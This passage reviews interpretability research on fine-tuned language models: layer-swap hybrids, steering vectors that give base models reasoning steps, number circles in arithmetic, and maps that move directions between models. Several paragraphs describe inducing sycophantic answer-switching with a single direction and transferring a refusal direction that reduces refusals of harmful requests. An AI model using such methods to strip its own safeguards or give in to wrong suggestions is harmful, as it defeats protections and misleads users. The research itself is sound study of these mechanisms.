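OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits when they ran on the output of the base model's early layers, and by 3.275 when they ran on the output of OpenMath2's own early layers. The late layers therefore kept their whole effect without mathematics training in the early layers. The interaction is −0.154, with an interval that includes zero.

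Instruction-tuned models gave a different result. Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen3, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen2.5 families, on prompts about conversation, formatting and safety. On average, the tuned late layers raised the margin by 2.439 when they received the tuned model's intermediate state, but by only 0.759, or 31% as much, when they received the base model's. The difference between the two effects, called the interaction, averaged 1.680 and was positive in every family.

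These figures also show how much the early layers contribute. Going from the base model to the tuned one raised the margin by 4.991 in total, which divides into three parts:

4.991 = 0.759 (late layers alone) + 2.552 (early layers alone) + 1.680 (only with both)

Transplanting the late layers closes 15% of the gap between the models, and transplanting the early layers closes 51%. The early part is also the larger part of each model, so this doesn't show that each early layer matters more. The interaction of 1.680 is the extra effect that either tuned part has when the other is also tuned. It shows that the two parts work together, but not that one supports the other.

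The contrast with OpenMath2 also appears among versions of the same Llama base, so differences between model families can't explain it. The next table uses prompts about instructions and formatting. Tulu is a series of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Effect after base state | Effect after tuned state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
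| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | 0.608 | 0.895 | 0.287 |
| Tulu, then DPO | 1.065 | 2.196 | 1.131 |
| Tulu, final | 1.041 | 2.407 | 1.365 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.018 | 2.070 | 1.053 |
| OpenMath2 | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |

When the late layers receive the base model's state, the last two Tulu models and Meta's model are nearly equal, and OpenMath2 is ahead of them. The instruction-tuned models gain their advantage only when their late layers follow their own early layers. This interaction also grows along the Tulu series. When Zhou used the same token pairs for every stage, the supervised model had 29% of the final interaction and the DPO model had 84%. The supervised model already chose the final model's token 57% of the time, so much of the behaviour appeared before most of the interaction did.

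Zhou suggests that, in instruction following, the early layers must work out what a prompt calls for, such as a format, a tone or a refusal, before the late layers can act on it. For mathematics, the base model's early layers may already do most of the processing needed from them. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the released models differ in their data, objectives and amount of training.

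Further training doesn't always create an interaction. In two lighter LoRA runs, one on code and one on biomedical text, the interaction was almost exactly zero on general prompts. But these runs improved prediction of their own subjects by less than 5%, which leaves little room for a large interaction. The biomedical model's interaction did reach 0.283 on biomedical prompts.

### The same answers to different requests

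To find out what makes late layers dependent, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer in one of four forms: plain text, JSON, XML, or text written backwards. One version of each model received an ordinary instruction naming the form. The other received an invented code, such as ::DAX::, which always stood for the same form but had no meaning for the base model. Everything else was the same, including the questions, target responses, number of updates and LoRA settings.

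Both versions learned the task, using the requested form on at least 99.8% of new questions. Their weight changes were similar in size within each base model. The margin in the four-cell test was between the first token of the correct response and the most likely alternative in the base model. The table shows how much higher the interaction was with codes than with ordinary instructions.

| Base model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
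|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.053 | 9.504 | 4.134 | 5.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.094 | 3.721 | 6.727 | 4.181 |

Codes increased the interaction in all six comparisons, though by very different amounts. The 95% interval for Qwen is 3.070 to 9.467, almost the full range of its three runs, so the direction is much more certain than the size. The choice of alternative token also matters. When Zhou counted only the correct token's logit, the increase hardly changed in Llama (4.129) but fell to 2.152 in Qwen.

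In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction was higher with codes than with ordinary instructions but still negative, so the late layers did more on the base model's state than on their own model's state. The experiment therefore shows that codes make late layers more dependent on their own model's state than instructions do, but it does not show that late layers trained on codes always fail in the base model.

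This is probably because the base model's early layers can already recognise a request for JSON. The new late layers can use that information when they receive the base state. The base state doesn't encode that ::DAX:: means JSON, so the late layers would have to make that connection themselves. They could in principle have learned to, since information about the code still reaches them through the residual stream, but training evidently put part of the translation into the early layers.

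Neither the responses nor the training targets distinguish the two versions, but their late layers differ in how well they work on the base model's state. The versions learned to respond to different requests, so they did not learn the same behaviour. This suggests that a forecaster should look at whether the base model already recognises the cue. A late-layer change that makes a model answer in French when a customer asks for French should then transplant better than one that makes it answer in French whenever an order number starts with 7. This is a guess about other fine-tunes, because the experiment covers only one kind of cue and four simple formats.

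### Whether the hybrids give a fair test

A model's late layers don't normally receive another model's early state, so the swap itself could cause the interaction. For instance, fine-tuning might have rotated the residual stream. Zhou found the rotation that best aligned the two models' states on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The interaction barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. This rules out a mismatch that one rotation could fix, but a subtler mismatch could still be the cause.

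The interaction was positive at every cut depth tested, from 40% of the way through the model to the last layer, but its size changed with depth. In four of the five families, swapping only the last three layers kept 52% of the interaction, and swapping only the last layer kept 23%.

The choice of token mattered more. The first disagreement is often at the very start of the answer (59% of cases for the Llama pair), where the models may differ mainly in how they begin. When Zhou used random later disagreements, the interaction fell to 56% of its original size. It was also positive, at about 1.5 logits, after text that either model had written on its own. Testing the same two tokens before the models disagreed gave only 3%, as expected if the measure responds to real differences.

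The result can also depend on the kind of prompt. On a separate set of mostly factual and mathematics questions, the instruction-tuned late layers raised the margin by 0.636 when they received the tuned model's own state, but lowered it by 1.176 when they received the base model's state. The transplant therefore moved the prediction away from the tuned model's choice. All these tests also used plain prompts without the chat format that instruction-tuned models normally receive.

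Another limit is that the hybrids chose single tokens and never wrote whole answers. Zhou did check that such tokens can affect whether a model solves a problem. Meta's Instruct model solved 74.9% of school mathematics problems when it continued from its own token at a point where it and the base model disagreed, and 71.7% when it continued from the base model's token. But the unmodified Instruct model wrote the continuation in both cases, so this test doesn't measure how well a hybrid would solve the problems.

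Hybrids can also behave unlike either of the models they combine. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) joined the first 8 layers of one version of the Apertus model to the remaining 24 layers of another, and asked the hybrids whether German textbook summaries were written by a human or an AI. In the table, a score of 0 means the model can't tell the two apart, and a negative score means it tends to get them the wrong way round.

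| First 8 layers | Last 24 layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |

Fine-tuning made the judgement worse, and the early layers account for all of the damage. The fine-tuned late layers improved the score by 0.16 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 0.46 when they followed the fine-tuned ones. However, both hybrids scored outside the range between the two real models, so the swap itself may have affected the results. When the task was to judge whether factual statements were true, Laubrock's hybrids stayed within 0.08 of that range, so swapping layers doesn't disturb these models in general. But the models were much better at that task, and a small disturbance matters more when a model is close to guessing.

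A swap may also fail at one checkpoint but succeed at a slightly later one. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested hybrids of speech recognition models by having them transcribe recordings. Early in some training runs, the models briefly became much worse and then recovered. Layers from the original and fine-tuned versions worked together badly around the worst point, but generally worked together better by the tenth update.

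### Locating preferences with single-layer swaps

In an earlier study, *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) used swaps to argue that training on human preferences acts through a few middle layers. He used Llama-3.2-1B, its Instruct version and 80 pairs of responses, and measured the log-probability of the response people preferred minus that of the one they rejected. Replacing the base model's activations at one layer with the Instruct model's raised this difference, most around layer 8 of 16. The reverse swap changed little in the Instruct model, and replacing activations with random noise had almost no effect.

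Despite its name, a single-layer swap may test much more than one layer. If it replaces the whole residual stream, as the description suggests, the state after layer 8 contains the work of all the layers up to that point. The swap into the base model is then a combination of tuned early layers and base late layers, and the reverse swap is the opposite combination. These are the two hybrids of the four-cell test, and their effects are enough to calculate the interaction:

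interaction = −(change in the base model + change in the Instruct model)

If the base model showed a large rise and the Instruct model almost no change, the interaction would be strongly negative. The Instruct model's late layers would then keep its preferences even with the base model's state at layer 8. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that layer 8 is a bottleneck, and it would be the opposite of what Zhou found in instruction-tuned pairs.

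It is also odd that Chaudhury reports little effect in the late layers. Swapping the state after the last layer should give the base model nearly everything the Instruct model has computed, so the effect there should be close to the full difference between the models. If that difference is small, the hybrid at layer 8 prefers the human choice much more strongly than the Instruct model does, and may be another combination that behaves unlike either parent. Reporting the margins of all four combinations would settle this.

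The supporting evidence doesn't resolve the problem. In a regression, layer 8 was the only layer where the distance between the two models' activations predicted the gain, but the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so larger distances went with smaller gains. In another test, activations recorded during the preferred response raised the measure and those recorded during the rejected response lowered it. These activations carry information about the words of the response, so they could have this effect without containing any general preference.

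### What the late layers need from the early ones

When late layers do depend on the tuned state, they may depend on it at only some tokens. Laubrock found that replacing the layer 16 state only at the tokens of the text being judged made almost no difference. Replacing it only at the question and the start of the answer, which come after the text, transferred the effect of fine-tuning in both directions. In the lower layers of Apertus, the tokens of the text also carried part of the effect.

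The missing part can also be fairly compact. For five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou moved the cut to layer 29 and measured how the tuned state differed from the base state. Adding this difference along only 256 directions closed 63% of the gap between the hybrid and the tuned model, while random changes closed none. Directions from the wrong fine-tuned version also had some effect, so the directions may reflect what several kinds of fine-tuning share.

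In some cases the base model's late layers don't need replacing. Gupta and colleagues studied models that give up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the responsible heads into aligned models hardly changed how often those models gave in. Copying a fine-tuned model's early layers into the base model made it give in more often. Adding one direction at layer 12 of the Llama base model also had this effect. The model then chose the suggested wrong answer on 87% of 120 test prompts, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. The test was not fully independent, because 45 of the prompts shared a question with the data used to find the direction, but a random direction of the same kind produced no increase.

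## Giving a base model the reasoning and arithmetic of its trained version

The repairs of misaligned models restored behaviour that those models had shown before fine-tuning. Transplanting an ability is a harder test, because the base model does the task badly without intervention. Two experiments from 2026 tried this by changing a base model's activations while it ran, one for step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and the other for arithmetic with months.

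### Sorting the steps of reasoning

Thinking models are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers usually make them from base models, either by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers or by distillation from a stronger model's written reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studied nine pairs of base and thinking models. Four of the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning (the Open-Reasoner-Zero, or ORZ, series), four by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, and one, QwQ-32B, by both.

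To identify the kinds of step each thinking model takes, the researchers first had the model answer 12,102 exam questions from many subjects and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. This is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Sparse autoencoders often have many thousands of features, but these had between 5 and 15, with at most three active for any sentence, so each feature had to cover a broad type of sentence. Another language model named each feature after reading example sentences for it. The categories for ORZ-32B include "Problem Decomposition" and "Numeric Calculation Steps", while those for the smallest distilled model include "Metacognitive Self-Prompts".

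The category names seem reasonable. A person who described ORZ-7B's 15 categories without seeing the labels agreed with them fully on eight and partly on six. It is less clear that the categories are distinct parts of the model. The researchers retrained one autoencoder five times and could match 93% of its features between runs, counting a cosine above 0.7 as a match. But they also report that features within a single autoencoder usually had cosines close to 1 with each other, so two different features could count as a match.

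### A hybrid of two models

For each category c, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector v inside the base model. They fed it the thinking model's own answers and found the tokens where it would have written something else. The autoencoder assigned each of these tokens to a category, based on the thinking model's activations. Training then adjusted the vectors, along with a small network that sets their strength α, until the base model was more likely to predict the thinking model's token. The vectors act about 37% of the way through the layers:

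h becomes h + α(h, c) × v(c)

The hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If they choose the same next token, it outputs that token. If their choices differ, it uses the thinking model's activations to determine the category, inserts the matching vector into the base model, and outputs the token the base model then chooses. The base model keeps all its own weights, unlike the hybrids in Zhou's four-cell test, which joined layers from two models.

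In one example, the problem is to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B gets this wrong. The hybrid with ORZ-32B first arrives at 1, writes that this looks too low, tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gives the correct answer of 17. The vectors act on about 12% of its tokens.

The table shows recovery on three sets of problems: school word problems (GSM8K), 500 competition problems (MATH500), and another 1,000 problems from the same competition collection.

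| Base model | Thinking model | School problems | MATH500 | Other competition problems | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
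| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

Recovery averages 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives an average of 11% for the distilled models, though the twelve figures in the table average 8.5%. At 32 billion weights, all three thinking models share a base and score within three points of each other on every set, yet the hybrid with ORZ-32B recovers about three to four times as much as the other two. The contrast therefore does not come from the base model or the size of the gap.

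The average is as high as 76% largely because of easy problems and small models. On competition problems, the hybrid recovers only about half the gap for the two larger ORZ models. Qwen2.5-32B solves 61.1% of MATH500 on its own, 81.8% as part of the hybrid, and 95.8% after reinforcement learning, so the hybrid lacks much of what ORZ-32B learned.

### What the controls rule out

Venhoff and colleagues ran four controls on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full method recovers about 77% of the gap for these models on school problems and MATH500 together. Applying the vector of a randomly chosen category reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrids worse than the base models (−28% and −13%), and randomising both the vectors and the categories gave −8% and −1%. The network that sets the strength therefore can't produce the gain alone.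 Steering at random tokens gave −8% for the small model and 28% for the large one.

The researchers also avoided the selection problem in the experiments that copied weight matrices between Phi models. They trained three sets of vectors for each pair and used 788 other questions to choose the best set.

None of the controls tests the effect of the prompt. The base model and the hybrid were only asked to answer the question, while the thinking models were also told to reason step by step. With the shorter prompt, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the school problems and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 77.3%, which suggests that something other than ability was holding the larger model back. Some of the hybrid's gain may come from making the base model set out its work, which an instruction could also have done. Consistent with this, the vectors that the hybrids with ORZ models used most were for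 behaviors such as calculation steps, stepwise analysis and declaring an answer. A base model with the step-by-step instruction would have been a useful fifth comparison.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues inserted vectors into a base model and trained them directly by reinforcement learning. These vectors accounted for a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. The last-layer vector mainly affected the first token of the answer, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

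### How much the thinking model supplies

If the hybrid always wrote the thinking model's token when the base and thinking models disagreed, it would reproduce the thinking model's answers. Recovery would be 100%, but we would learn nothing about reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to approximate this behavior, so the result needs some evidence that the base model contributes more than the tokens on which both models agree.

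They argue that so few steered tokens can't carry the correct answers. This is not very convincing, because the hybrid intervenes at every disagreement, so the low percentage shows how rarely the models disagree. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) would lead one to expect this, since it found that reinforcement learning substantially changed only a small fraction of a model's token predictions. A test from that paper could help here. It inserts a few tokens sampled from the trained model into the base model's text, and the reverse. If inserting tokens at some of the hybrid's disagreements closed as much of the gap as steering at all of them, the vectors would add little to the explanation.

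The small number of vectors is a better argument. One vector serves for every calculation in a category, so it can't contain the result of any particular one, and the base model has to work that out from the text. At least for models trained by reinforcement learning, this supports the first half of the paper's title, since the base model can carry out many of the steps once something triggers them.

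There is less evidence for the second half of the claim, that thinking models learn when to use these steps. The hybrid's timing comes from a running copy of the thinking model, which also shows every token where the base model is about to diverge from it. This is much more information than a rule for when to check a result or split up a problem would provide. Training a small classifier to make these decisions from the base model's own activations would test this more directly.

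For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues conclude that training changes the reasoning steps themselves, because the student copies a teacher that reasons in ways the base model lacks. This is consistent with the low recovery, but they acknowledge that the vectors may not be good enough. R1-Distill-32B differs from its base model on about twice as many tokens as ORZ-32B does, so a handful of vectors has much more to reproduce.

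### Reasoning directions that did not transfer

The hybrid's vectors were trained in the model that uses them, so moving a direction from a thinking model to another model would be a truer transplant. There was some reason to expect this to work, because Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had computed directions in R1-distilled models for behaviours such as backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples. Adding a direction to the model it came from made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

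In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to move directions of this kind from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three language models labelled the sentences in each model's solutions to programming problems. The researchers used the labels to calculate six directions at layer 13 of the donor, then converted them to the recipient's activation space with a nearest-neighbour map between paired tokens. They then checked whether the recipient's activations along each direction correlated with how often it showed the corresponding behaviour.

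| Direction | Correlation with the behaviour in the recipient |
|---|---|
| Changing strategy | 0.031 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −0.002 |
| Correcting itself | 0.004 |
| Verifying a result | −0.019 |
| Restating the problem | −0.053 |
| Splitting into subgoals | 0.160 |

The first four are indistinguishable from zero. The p-values imply around 2,500 solutions, so too little data is not the reason. The fifth is negligible and has the wrong sign. Only the direction for subgoals shows a positive relation, and it also correlates with problem difficulty (0.132), so it may not be specific to the behaviour.

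A correlation doesn't show whether adding a direction would change what the recipient does. Gjølbye and colleagues steered the recipient with four of the directions and report no consistent effect on accuracy, length or behaviour as the strength increased, but they give no figures. The map may be the reason, since matching nearest neighbours is a crude way to relate two models' activations and no separate test shows how much of a direction it preserves. The models may also be less closely related than their names suggest. The 1.5B model in the same distilled series descends from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and Wang found that the mathematics models had drifted far from the general ones.

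The directions may also be poor. Gjølbye and colleagues used a similar regression to find a direction for problem difficulty, and steering with it had no more effect than steering with a random direction, even in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model they found it in. The failed transfer is therefore good evidence against this procedure but much weaker evidence against moving reasoning directions in general. Sinii and colleagues report that their vectors do transfer to other models of the same family, but they trained those vectors to raise the model's reward, whereas Gjølbye and colleagues fitted theirs to labels on sentences.

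### Months on a circle

Researchers have a much more exact account of what the model represents in arithmetic. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" According to earlier research, the model treats June as 6, adds 4 to get 10, and turns 10 into October. It answers every question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3% of the 1,074 questions when sums go up to 96.

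The model represents each number as a set of points on circles. On a circle with period T, the number v sits at

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point, so a number's position gives its last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the circle with period 20 separates 3 from 13. In the real model, the points are scattered around these ideal positions. Todd and colleagues trained an ordinary LoRA on questions with sums up to 24, which raised accuracy over the full range to 71.9%. They found that the points had moved closer to their circles.

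They then tried training on the circles alone. A second LoRA, of rank 1, changed the MLP in layer 4 and never received any signal about whether an answer was right. Its loss depended only on activations at the last token in layer 18, where the model adds the two numbers:

loss = average over numbers of (distance from a number's average position to its ideal position)² / r² + λ × (new spread / old spread − τ)²

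Here r is the typical distance of the base model's average positions from their centre. The second term, with its constants λ and τ, controls how far individual questions scatter around the average. The loss covered eight circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and the same four periods for the offset.

This LoRA reached 73.3%. Training on eight random planes instead gave 28.4%, and assigning the numbers to the wrong points gave 10.2%, both worse than no training. The two headline scores come from the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues used sums from 25 to 36 to choose the settings, both LoRAs scored 62.8%. An account of how the base model represents numbers was still enough to design training that worked about as well as training on the answers.

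### The explained part and the part that carries the gain

If the cleaner circles cause the trained model's improvement, copying them into the base model should improve it too. Todd and colleagues ran both models on every question and replaced the base model's activations at layer 18 with the trained model's, only within the planes of the eight circles. For comparison, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's on all the questions, found the directions in which they differed most, and replaced the activations along those directions instead.

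| Replaced in the base model | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
| Planes of the eight circles | 37.3% | 3% |
| Top difference direction | 49.2% | 35% |
| Top 16 difference directions | 68.9% | 88% |
| Top 64 difference directions | 73.0% | 99% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 2% |

The planes that training had targeted do no better than random directions, while 64 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions account for almost all of the gain. An improvement can therefore come from somewhere other than the part of a model that researchers can explain and have good reason to think matters.

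Todd and colleagues then tested what the difference directions contain by replacing each question's values in the top 16 with the average over all questions that had the same sum. Accuracy was still 60.5%. Averaging over questions with the same offset gave 22.2%, and averaging over those with the same starting month gave 20.7%. The directions therefore mostly hold the sum, while the eight circles held the two numbers being added. Training had made the inputs cleaner, and the model then produced a better sum somewhere else. By the end of layer 18, it may be too late for cleaner inputs to help.

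So the failed patch doesn't show that the circles are irrelevant. The model also represents the sum on circles, which became sharper during training, and the paper reports no attempt to patch those. The successful patch is also limited, because it requires running the trained model on every question and comes close to supplying the answer, as when Goat's value fetchers gave Llama-7B the name of the object. The base model still has to turn a sum such as 46 into October, but it evidently does this fairly well, so most of its mistakes must come from the addition.

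A second task gave a similar result. The model had to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. To do this, it tracks the number of characters since the last break, representing the count as a position on a helix, a curve that circles and rises as the count grows. The base model missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Training on the helix alone reduced this error to 7.3, and training on the text itself reduced it to 4.6. Copying the helix coordinates from either trained model into the base model reduced it only to 12.9.

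This time, no small set of directions worked at the layer where the training was applied. The top 64 difference directions from the helix-trained model had no effect there, while the top 1,024 closed 68% of the gap. In later layers, the top 64 closed about as much. Unlike in the months task, the training also had side effects, lowering the score on a general knowledge test from 65.4% to 62.5%.

Another test suggests why copying the helix achieved so little. Todd and colleagues had used linear probes to find the helix's directions, but erasing those directions from the base model hardly changed its errors at the line widths used in training. Erasing three other directions, along which the model's average activations vary most with the count, raised the error at a width of 150 characters from 7.6 to 22.5. The later layers apparently get the count mainly from directions the probes did not find.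 Venhoff and colleagues had anticipated this problem in their reasoning models, so they used the autoencoder's features only to sort the steps and trained separate vectors to produce those steps.

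## Moving directions and word embeddings between models trained separately

Separately trained models don't share coordinates the way a base model and its fine-tuned version usually do. Their residual streams often differ even in width, the number of entries in each token's vector. The width is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so a direction from one has the wrong number of entries for the other. To move directions between such models, researchers run both on the same texts and learn to convert one model's activations into the other's.

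### A map between two models

The researcher picks a layer in each model, records both models' activations on thousands of texts, and uses linear regression to find a matrix M and a constant vector b such that

recipient activation ≈ M × (donor activation) + b

M has one row for each entry in the recipient and one column for each entry in the donor, so the two models can have different widths. If the models split text into different tokens, the researcher can compare them at the last token, where both have processed the whole text. The texts can be ordinary web pages and don't need to include examples of the behaviour in question.

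Suppose the donor has width 2 and the recipient width 3, and the regression finds that a donor activation (x, y) corresponds to

(x + 5, 2y, x + y + 1)

The constant b is then (5, 0, 1). The donor activation (3, 1) corresponds to (8, 2, 5) in the recipient. Adding the steering direction (1, −1) changes the donor activation to (4, 0), which corresponds to (9, 0, 5). The matching change in the recipient is the difference between the two recipient activations, (1, −2, 0). This equals M times the steering direction, because b cancels in the subtraction.

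If we added the constant anyway, the direction would become (6, −2, 1), which is mostly the constant. The opposite direction, (−1, 1), would become (4, 2, 1). The cosine between these two results would be 0.72, when it should be −1. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) includes the constant in its formula for moving steering directions. The harm this does depends on how large the constant is relative to the mapped direction.

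A probe needs a different rule because it reads an activation instead of changing it. Suppose the donor's probe is also (1, −1), so its score is x − y. To use it on the recipient, we have to work out x and y from the recipient's activation, which takes a map in the reverse direction. Here x is the first entry minus 5, and y is half the second entry. The score is therefore the first entry, minus half the second, minus 5, and the probe becomes (1, −0.5, 0). The 5 shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which text scores higher. If R is the matrix of the reverse map and w is the probe, the general rule is

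w · (donor activation) ≈ (Rᵀw) · (recipient activation) + a constant

where Rᵀ, the transpose of R, is R with its rows and columns exchanged.

The vector (1, −1) becomes (1, −2, 0) for steering and (1, −0.5, 0) for probing. The map doubles y, so a push along y must be twice as large in the recipient, while a probe must give the doubled number half the weight. Using the steering rule for a probe can reverse how it ranks activations. The donor's probe gives (3, 1) a score of 2 and (6, 3) a score of 3, but (1, −2, 0) would give the corresponding recipient activations scores of 4 and −1.

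In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) derive both rules and test what happens when one replaces the other. They fit the forward and reverse maps separately because no exact inverse exists when the models' widths differ. The two rules agree only when the map rotates activations without stretching them.

### Small models steering larger relatives

The easiest case is two models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Bello and colleagues fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and used them to transfer a direction that controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The mapped direction reduced refusals about as well as the recipient's own, both from the smaller model to the larger and from the larger to the smaller, although each plotted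 point averages only 15 answers.

They also steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions about its own behaviour, once with its own directions and once with the 2B model's. The two sets of scores correlated strongly on most tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same 9B model answered the same questions both times, so the scores would correlate even if neither set of directions had any effect.

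Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, studied the same two sizes of Gemma in more detail. They fitted the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty when either failed to undo the other. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a direction from the difference between activations on that language and on English. They then steered the models on 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language, and counted the answers in the target language. The table shows some of the results for the 9B model.

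| Language | 9B model's own direction | Direction from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

Over all 20 languages, the directions computed from the 9B model's own activations averaged 32%, and those transferred from the smaller model averaged 22%. For seven languages, the transferred direction produced at most 4%, while the model's own produced between 17% and 87%. For French, the transferred direction worked much better than the model's own. The 9B model can evidently write French, but its own direction was a poor way to make it do so. Recovery for French would be over 700%, which reflects the weak comparison more than the quality of the transfer.

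Directions for languages that are common in web text transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text, so the data presumably included few activations from the rarer languages. That can't be the whole reason, because the Greek direction transferred better from the 9B model to the 2B model, where it produced Greek 48% of the time. Directions for following instructions, such as a required format, also transferred less well than those for common languages. Chen and colleagues computed the instruction directions at the end of a chat prompt and suspect that the map failed on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, which don't occur in web text.

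*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest difference in model size, moving a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion weights. The direction makes a reasoning model check its work less often. Vitenko built it using two networks trained on the 1.7B model's activations. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the description to indicate that the solution would simply continue. The direction is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

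Vitenko added this direction at paragraph breaks while the models solved 400 mathematics problems. The random directions went through the same maps.

| Model | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, random direction | Change in accuracy | Change on competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (donor) | 30.2% | | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −6.6% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.2% | −7.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
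| Qwen3-235B | 35.1% | −3.5% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Random directions made the solutions longer, so the savings don't come from the map or from disturbing the model in general. The random result for the largest model comes from a different set of questions. The mapped direction also saved more than a direction Vitenko computed inside the larger models by taking the difference between their average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before doubtful ones. This second direction saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model.

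The savings are similar at every size partly because of the tuning. For each larger model, Vitenko chose, from the steering strengths that barely reduced accuracy on development questions, the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can produce this effect in all four models, but not that it is equally strong in each. The losses on competition problems also transferred. Some of the checks that the direction removes are probably necessary on hard problems.

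### Reading another model's activations

The describing and rebuilding networks took much more training than the direction, so it would be useful to move them too. Vitenko mapped the larger models' activations into the 1.7B model's coordinates, had the original networks describe and rebuild them, and mapped the result back. This preserved 33% of the variance in activations on web and chat text for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model, compared with 63% when the networks were used on the 1.7B model. The maps alone preserved 58% for the 8B model and 69% for the 30B model, so most of the loss occurred when the networks put the activations into words.

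The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Vitenko compared places where the small and large model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The difference between the two descriptions correlated with this difference in likelihood at only 0.07 to 0.19. The descriptions were mostly about the text that both models had read.

A direction is easier to move because only one vector has to stay roughly intact, and the researcher can correct its length by adjusting the strength. The describing network depends on much more of the activation. Chen and colleagues found a similar loss with a sparse autoencoder, which left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma-2-2B and 42% after they moved it to the 9B model. The moved autoencoder can use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Still, in a pair of Pythia models, starting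 further training from a transferred autoencoder saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to reach a high level of accuracy.

Probes require less of the mapping because each one reads a single property. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the 70-million-weight Pythia model and applied them to mapped activations from the 160-million-weight model. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as ones trained directly on the larger model.

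### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering across Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, three models from different companies. They fitted the maps on 12,800 texts from Wikipedia and moved two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review.

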